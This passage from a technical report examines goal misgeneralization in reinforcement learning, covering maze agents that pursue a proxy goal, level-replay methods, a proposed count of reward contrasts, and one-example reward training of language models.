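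Their Theorem 2 gives the ideal version of this idea. If a policy's regret in its worst level is within ε of the lowest achievable, then its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so an average regret of at most ε in any mixture of levels. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't involve α, because the search for the worst level can include any level, however rare it is in training.

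The researchers tested two practical methods. The first, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels. Part of the time, it draws new levels with the usual share α of distinguishing levels, lets the mouse play them, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. The policy doesn't learn from these trials. The rest of the time, it trains on levels from the store. Once a distinguishing level is in the store, the mouse can play it repeatedly until the regret on that level falls.

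ACCEL, the other method, also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used. It adds or removes walls or moves the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, these alterations never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, or changed the number of keys and chests, so they could produce distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also computed the true maximum with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

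In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate worked at α = 1%, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. ACCEL with the true maximum was the most robust. It avoided goal misgeneralization in all three tasks at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels by chance in 200 million steps. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust overall.

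With copying, 16 levels could be enough, which is important evidence about dilution. The rewards, time limit and network were the same as in ordinary training, and only how often the policy trained on distinguishing levels changed. Ordinary training at small shares therefore failed because disambiguating episodes had too little influence on the policy, not because such an episode can't teach the true goal in these mazes.

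Variations on the copying step support this. When each altered copy could turn back into an ordinary level with probability 1 − α, the method could not multiply the rare distinguishing levels as easily and did worse. When the alterations could put the cheese anywhere, the method filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0.

Selecting levels for low returns instead of high regret failed badly. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, about 80% of the stored levels had unreachable cheese and so contained no reward difference to learn from. The agents didn't even learn to solve ordinary mazes.

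### Why replay failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, and a mouse that has learned to gather keys seldom opens all three by chance. If it has never done so in a level, the record for that level stays low, and so does the estimated regret.

The following invented figures show how the selection can go wrong:

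| | Best possible return | Best return so far | Current return | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing level | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary level | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The mouse has far more to learn in the distinguishing level, but the estimate ranks the ordinary one higher. ACCEL then makes copies of the ordinary level, which probably explains why its greater flexibility made the results worse. The method worked when it used the true maximum.

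GRPO has the same difficulty when every attempt at a problem fails. Replay makes rare contrasts more frequent, but with the practical estimate, the agent must already have produced some of them. Cheese in the Corner is easier in this respect because a single lucky visit to the cheese shows that the level is worth close to 1.

Regret also depends on the size of the reward difference. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a small region near the corner, the replay methods still selected those levels more often than chance, but this only sometimes prevented misgeneralization. Ordinary training did poorly at every region size they tried.

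### Language-model agents

Language models trained with rewards can also learn to follow a misleading cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and in the main experiments every factual question carried an irrelevant tag, such as a label resembling a web index. After GRPO training, the researchers added the tag to mathematics problems, for which searching is useless. The agent searched on 40.1% of grade-school problems with the tag and 0.9% without it.

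Every factual question had the tag and no mathematics problem did, so nothing in training separated the tag from the need to search. Adding a few tagged mathematics problems might not have taught the agent much, because the reward depended only on the final answer, and an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The agent's accuracy on grade-school problems was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it. If the extra searches caused all of that drop, each one lost the agent, on average, only about 4% of the reward for a correct answer. An episode can therefore break the pattern without its reward distinguishing the tag from the need to search.

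The imbalance in the training set didn't determine the outcome by itself. When the researchers put code-related tags on the mathematics problems instead, with the same imbalance, the agent didn't learn to run unnecessary code on factual questions from the same source as its training questions. During training, it had improved steadily at factual questions but barely at mathematics. The researchers suggest that a shortcut forms only once the agent can use the tool well.

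The search shortcut disappeared when 0.5 was subtracted from the reward for every tool call that a separate language model judged unnecessary. This penalty comes at the step where the mistake happens, but it also adds information about which tool calls are mistakes, which the original reward didn't provide. The improvement therefore doesn't show what would happen if the original reward arrived earlier.

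*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) studies a model that rates image quality and compares only two conditions. It reports that reward training with a cue that predicted people's ratings made the model depend on the cue, while training with the same cue assigned independently of the ratings largely removed the dependence. Because it tested no shares in between, the comparison doesn't show how many conflicting examples the model needed.

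No published study appears to vary episode length or reward delay while keeping α fixed and then measure which goal the agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a 128-step limit throughout, and Brown and Young always used 200 steps. A direct test could keep the mazes and the share of disambiguating episodes the same but vary how long the mouse waits for its reward. It would also have to compare agents after the same number of disambiguating episodes, since fewer long episodes fit in a fixed number of steps. Training the same network on labelled routes through the same mazes would then show how many episodes it takes to teach as much as one label.

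## Counting reward events instead of episodes

Ordinary training needed a ten times larger share of disambiguating levels in one maze task than in another with the same grid and the same training method. The share leaves out whether the mouse ever tried the other branch, how much reward depended on it, and whether the decisive turn got the credit. All three can go into a single count, measured in labels:

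worth in labels ≈ Σ πᵢ · Δᵢ · qᵢ

The sum runs over the disambiguating episodes. πᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the true-goal branch, Δᵢ is the reward difference, and πᵢΔᵢ is the ratio of an episode's push at the junction to a label's. The new factor, qᵢ, is the fraction of the reward difference that reaches the decisive action. It equals the average advantage of the true-goal branch minus that of the proxy branch, divided by Δᵢ. An accurate critic gives q = 1. At λ = 0.95, the critic that expected cheese in the corner gave an advantage difference of 0.33 instead of 0.91, so q was 0.36.

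π represents the chance of a contrast, because two independent attempts take different branches with probability 2π(1 − π), which is nearly proportional to π when π is small.

No published study appears to have proposed or tested this formula. It is exact for the average update at a single two-way choice under a plain policy gradient, but only a rough guide in other cases.

The total has to be a sum over episodes because multiplying averages can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that in half of the disambiguating mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse takes either branch equally often and Δ = 0. In the other half, Δ = 1 but the mouse never turns towards the cheese. Multiplying the average π of 0.25 by the average Δ of 0.5 gives an eighth of a label per episode, although the true figure is zero in every maze.

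The factors also affect one another. Moving the cheese closer to the corner makes success more common but shrinks Δ, and q can approach 1 only after a critic has trained on both successes and failures in such mazes.

### A hundred episodes in ten thousand

Suppose a mouse plays 10,000 episodes with α = 1%, so 100 of them are disambiguating. As before, it finds the cheese by accident on 20% of its trips to the corner, so Δ = 0.8, and its critic is accurate. The 100 episodes are equivalent to 4 labels at π = 5% and 40 at π = 50%.

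In a real run, π changes as the episodes arrive. The table follows the average update, with a learning rate at which 100 disambiguating episodes are just enough to take the mouse from 5% to 50%. It assumes that ordinary mazes do not change π.

| Disambiguating episodes so far | π | Worth of 100 episodes at this π | Labels with the same effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 7% | 5.5 | 1.2 |
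| 50 | 11% | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 75 | 21% | 17 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 50% | 40 | 12.5 |

The hundred episodes teach about as much as 12.5 labels would, and more than half of that comes from the last 25 episodes. On average, the hundred include 16 turns towards the cheese, 17 accidental rewards and 67 failures. With the faulty critic (q = 0.36), the range of 4 to 40 labels would fall to between 1.4 and 14.

Noise can't be added to the product as another factor, because much of it comes from other episodes. Suppose every episode also contains 99 irrelevant fifty-fifty choices, each of which moves the decisive choice a tenth as far as its own update does, and the mouse fails one ordinary maze in ten. Before multiplying by the learning rate, 100 disambiguating episodes push z by a total of 3.8 at π = 5% and 20 at π = 50%. The typical noise in that total is about 15 in both cases, nearly all of it from the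 9,900 ordinary mazes. If the mouse stopped failing ordinary mazes, the noise would drop to about 3, and even the push of 3.8 at π = 5%, which is worth 4 labels, would exceed it.

### Several contrasts in one episode

A long episode could be worth more than one label because it can contain more than one contrast. Suppose the mouse passes five junctions, each with its own cheese and its own reward. With Δ = 0.8, the episode is worth 2 labels at π = 50% and 0.2 at π = 5%. An episode can thus be worth more than a single minority example, although the natural comparison is with five labels, one for each junction. If the five choices instead share one final reward, each accounts for about a fifth of the difference, and the episode is worth 0.4 labels at π = 50%.

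An episode can give several rewards without giving several contrasts between the goals. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Keys and Chests task, a distinguishing level can give three rewards that barely separate the goals if the mouse has time to open every chest.

### One training example, a million attempts

Repeated attempts at the same situation might be enough, in which case the number of different disambiguating situations would hardly matter. The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a single mathematics problem. Training on the best problem they found raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks from 17.6%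 to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems raised the same two scores to 73.6% and 35.9%.

The researchers trained the model on a single example, filling each batch with 128 copies of the problem. The model made 8 attempts at each copy, or 1,024 per training step. The researchers saw no overfitting until after about 1,400 steps, or more than 1.4 million attempts.

Many of those attempts produced contrasts. In another of their successful examples, the problem is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually reached the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048, but only 6.3% of its answers matched the recorded answer of 12.8. At that success rate, about 41% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, so about 52 groups in one training step would provide a contrast.

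Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet test scores kept rising. GRPO gives no advantage when every attempt in a group succeeds, but Wang and colleagues point out that a training term encouraging varied outputs kept causing occasional mistakes. At 99.5% accuracy, about 4% of groups, or five per step, would still contain both successes and failures.

They also changed the recorded answer to the sail problem. The model reached 73.4% on MATH500 with the more precise answer, 12.7. It reached 64.4% with an answer it could never guess, and so never earn a reward for, which is about the same as with the variety term and no reward. It reached only 57.0% with 4, which is wrong but guessable. These results favour counting reward events, since the problem was the same each time and only the rewards changed.

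However, most of the improvement probably wasn't in mathematics. Rewarding the model for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, raised its score to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem raised it to 72.8%, so only about 7 of the 37 points gained depended on correctness.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment with other models and with logic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?*, and found that the result depends heavily on what the model can already do. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, using the example chosen by the original selection method.

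| Test | Before training | One example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Operation (applying newly defined operations) | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

The model never solved the selected logic puzzle at the start, so it had no successful attempts to compare with its failures. The researchers then tried two puzzles that it solved in 5 of 16 and 1 of 16 attempts. The model learned both within a few dozen steps and got better at puzzles of the same type, but not at other types. Similarly, a mouse that replays one maze might learn to find the cheese in similar mazes but still head for the corner in others.

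Memorized test problems may also have inflated the mathematics scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards, not random ones, brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorization in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo models.

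Wu, Wang and colleagues found no sign of memorization in the Operation problems, where one example still raised the score by 42 points, so memorization can't explain everything. Existing ability is the better explanation. If a mouse can already navigate and only has to change its destination, repeating a few situations could help a lot. Results from the replay method ACCEL support this. It succeeded with only about 16 randomly drawn distinguishing levels, although it also varied the walls and starting points in the copies it made.

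### Settling on the proxy early

The same disambiguating episodes can be worth less if they come later. In the earlier example, the mouse drifted towards the corner as it trained on ordinary mazes, and trips to the cheese fell from 25% to 4% of all trips to the cheese or the corner. With Δ = 0.8, 100 disambiguating episodes are worth 20 labels before the drift and about 3 after it.

Agents can settle on the worse option even when every episode is disambiguating. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options with rewards of 1 and 0. They used a fixed baseline of −1 and the natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. Both rewards exceed the baseline, so each update makes the agent more likely to repeat whichever option it just picked. In 100 runs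 at each of three learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse option, with the highest failure rate at the largest learning rate.

They also derive a lower bound on the probability that the agent picks the worse option forever. For a mouse that starts at π = 5% with a learning rate of 0.1, the bound is 58%, so the mouse would probably never turn towards the cheese, however many disambiguating episodes it played.

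A baseline of −1 is extreme, and with any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, both outcomes push the agent the right way. But Chung and colleagues found a similar failure with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, where the best option had an initial probability of only 0.6%. Some runs settled on the 0.7 option even with the baseline that minimizes noise. That option resembles a proxy that usually collects part of the reward. When the baseline was the expected reward, which an accurate critic supplies, all the runs they show reached the best option, though sometimes slowly.

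Two later papers explain why. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that a method can be guaranteed to reach the best policy only if it commits slowly to worse actions when it keeps sampling them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the expected reward as a baseline can ensure that the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges in the two-option problem, but this can take a very long time when π is small.

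Forced exploration is another remedy. Chung and colleagues prove that an agent converges to the best option if it samples every action with a large enough probability at each step, regardless of its current policy. The mouse would sometimes have to turn towards the cheese even after it had come to prefer the corner.

Disambiguating mazes can come too early, though. A mouse that can't yet navigate will often get lost on the way to the cheese, which makes Δ small. These mazes are probably most useful once the mouse can reach most places but still tries the alternatives.

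### Minority examples vary in worth too

What a minority example teaches depends on the network and the rest of the data, although this report has so far treated the label as a fixed unit. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Hair colour was correlated with gender, and the researchers gave extra weight to the groups that broke the correlation. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of training images and 25.6% of test images in its worst group. The largest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of test images in their worst group.

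The large networks had memorized the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that such networks tend to learn solutions that require memorizing as few examples as possible. If the misleading feature is informative and the minority is small, a network that relies on that feature and memorizes the exceptions has to memorize fewer examples than one that relies on the right feature.

Discarding majority examples helped much more than giving minority examples extra weight. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data, with groups of equal size, did about as well as a small network trained on all of it. In Waterbirds, cutting each group to the size of the smallest would leave 224 images and reduce the number of minority examples from 240 to 112. Fewer minority examples can therefore teach more if they make up a larger share of the data, so the value of a label also depends on that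 share.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) investigates where a network stores these exceptions. The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds. They then switched off up to three of its channels, which they call neurons, choosing those with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups but by only about 2 in the majority groups. Altering such neurons left minority accuracy on test images relatively stable, as we would expect if the neurons had stored particular training images.

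This probably isn't the whole explanation. The network classified only 48% and 70% of the training images correctly in the two minority groups, so it hadn't memorized all of them, and most of its correct answers stayed correct without those neurons.

Reward training can also overfit an example without losing its wider benefit. After 1,860 steps on the sail problem, Wang and colleagues' model mixed correct calculations with multilingual gibberish when it solved that problem, but it still scored 74% on MATH500 and wrote normal solutions there. An exchange rate based on update size can't capture such differences.

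### What a training team could log

A team could estimate the count from records of repeated attempts at the same situation:

| What to record | What it helps estimate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts took each branch, and how often scores within a group differed | π and the chance of a contrast | Accidents make scores differ when every attempt pursued the same goal |
| Average reward on each branch | Δ | A rare branch gives few samples |
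| Average advantage at the step where attempts diverge, and at the other steps | q | A large advantage elsewhere can hide a small one at the decisive step |

Suppose eight mice enter one maze. Two turn towards the cheese and reach it. The other six head for the corner, and one of them finds the cheese by accident. This gives estimates of π = 2/8 = 0.25 and Δ = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. If the average advantage at the turn was +0.4 for the cheese and −0.1 for the corner, the gap is 0.5, so q = 0.5/0.83 = 0.6. Each attempt was therefore worth 0.25 × 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.125 labels, and all eight together were worth one label.

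The gap in advantage equals Δ times q, so a team could calculate the total without measuring Δ and q separately, but measuring both shows what to fix. If Δ is small, the team needs situations where the goals earn more clearly different rewards. If q is small, it needs a better critic or another way to assign credit.

A team that doesn't know the proxy can't label the branches in advance, but it can look for the first step at which attempts at the same situation diverge and compare the rewards that followed. Restoring the state there and trying both actions would help separate the effect of the choice from later luck. If every attempt makes the same choice, there is nothing to compare, so when a situation has no recorded contrast, the goals may agree there or the agent may never have tried the alternative.

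Wang and colleagues ranked training problems by a simpler record, how much the model's success rate on each problem varied during training. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average score of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones. But Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the selected example didn't consistently beat random ones. A success rate can vary because the model is learning to format its answers, so we can't tell from this record which action got the credit.

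Early in their logic-puzzle runs, Wu, Wang and colleagues sometimes drew two batches in a row in which no group had differing scores, and their program trained on the second batch anyway. Even a basic count of contrasts would show this wasted training, because it would record zero for the second batch, while a count of episodes would include the whole batch.
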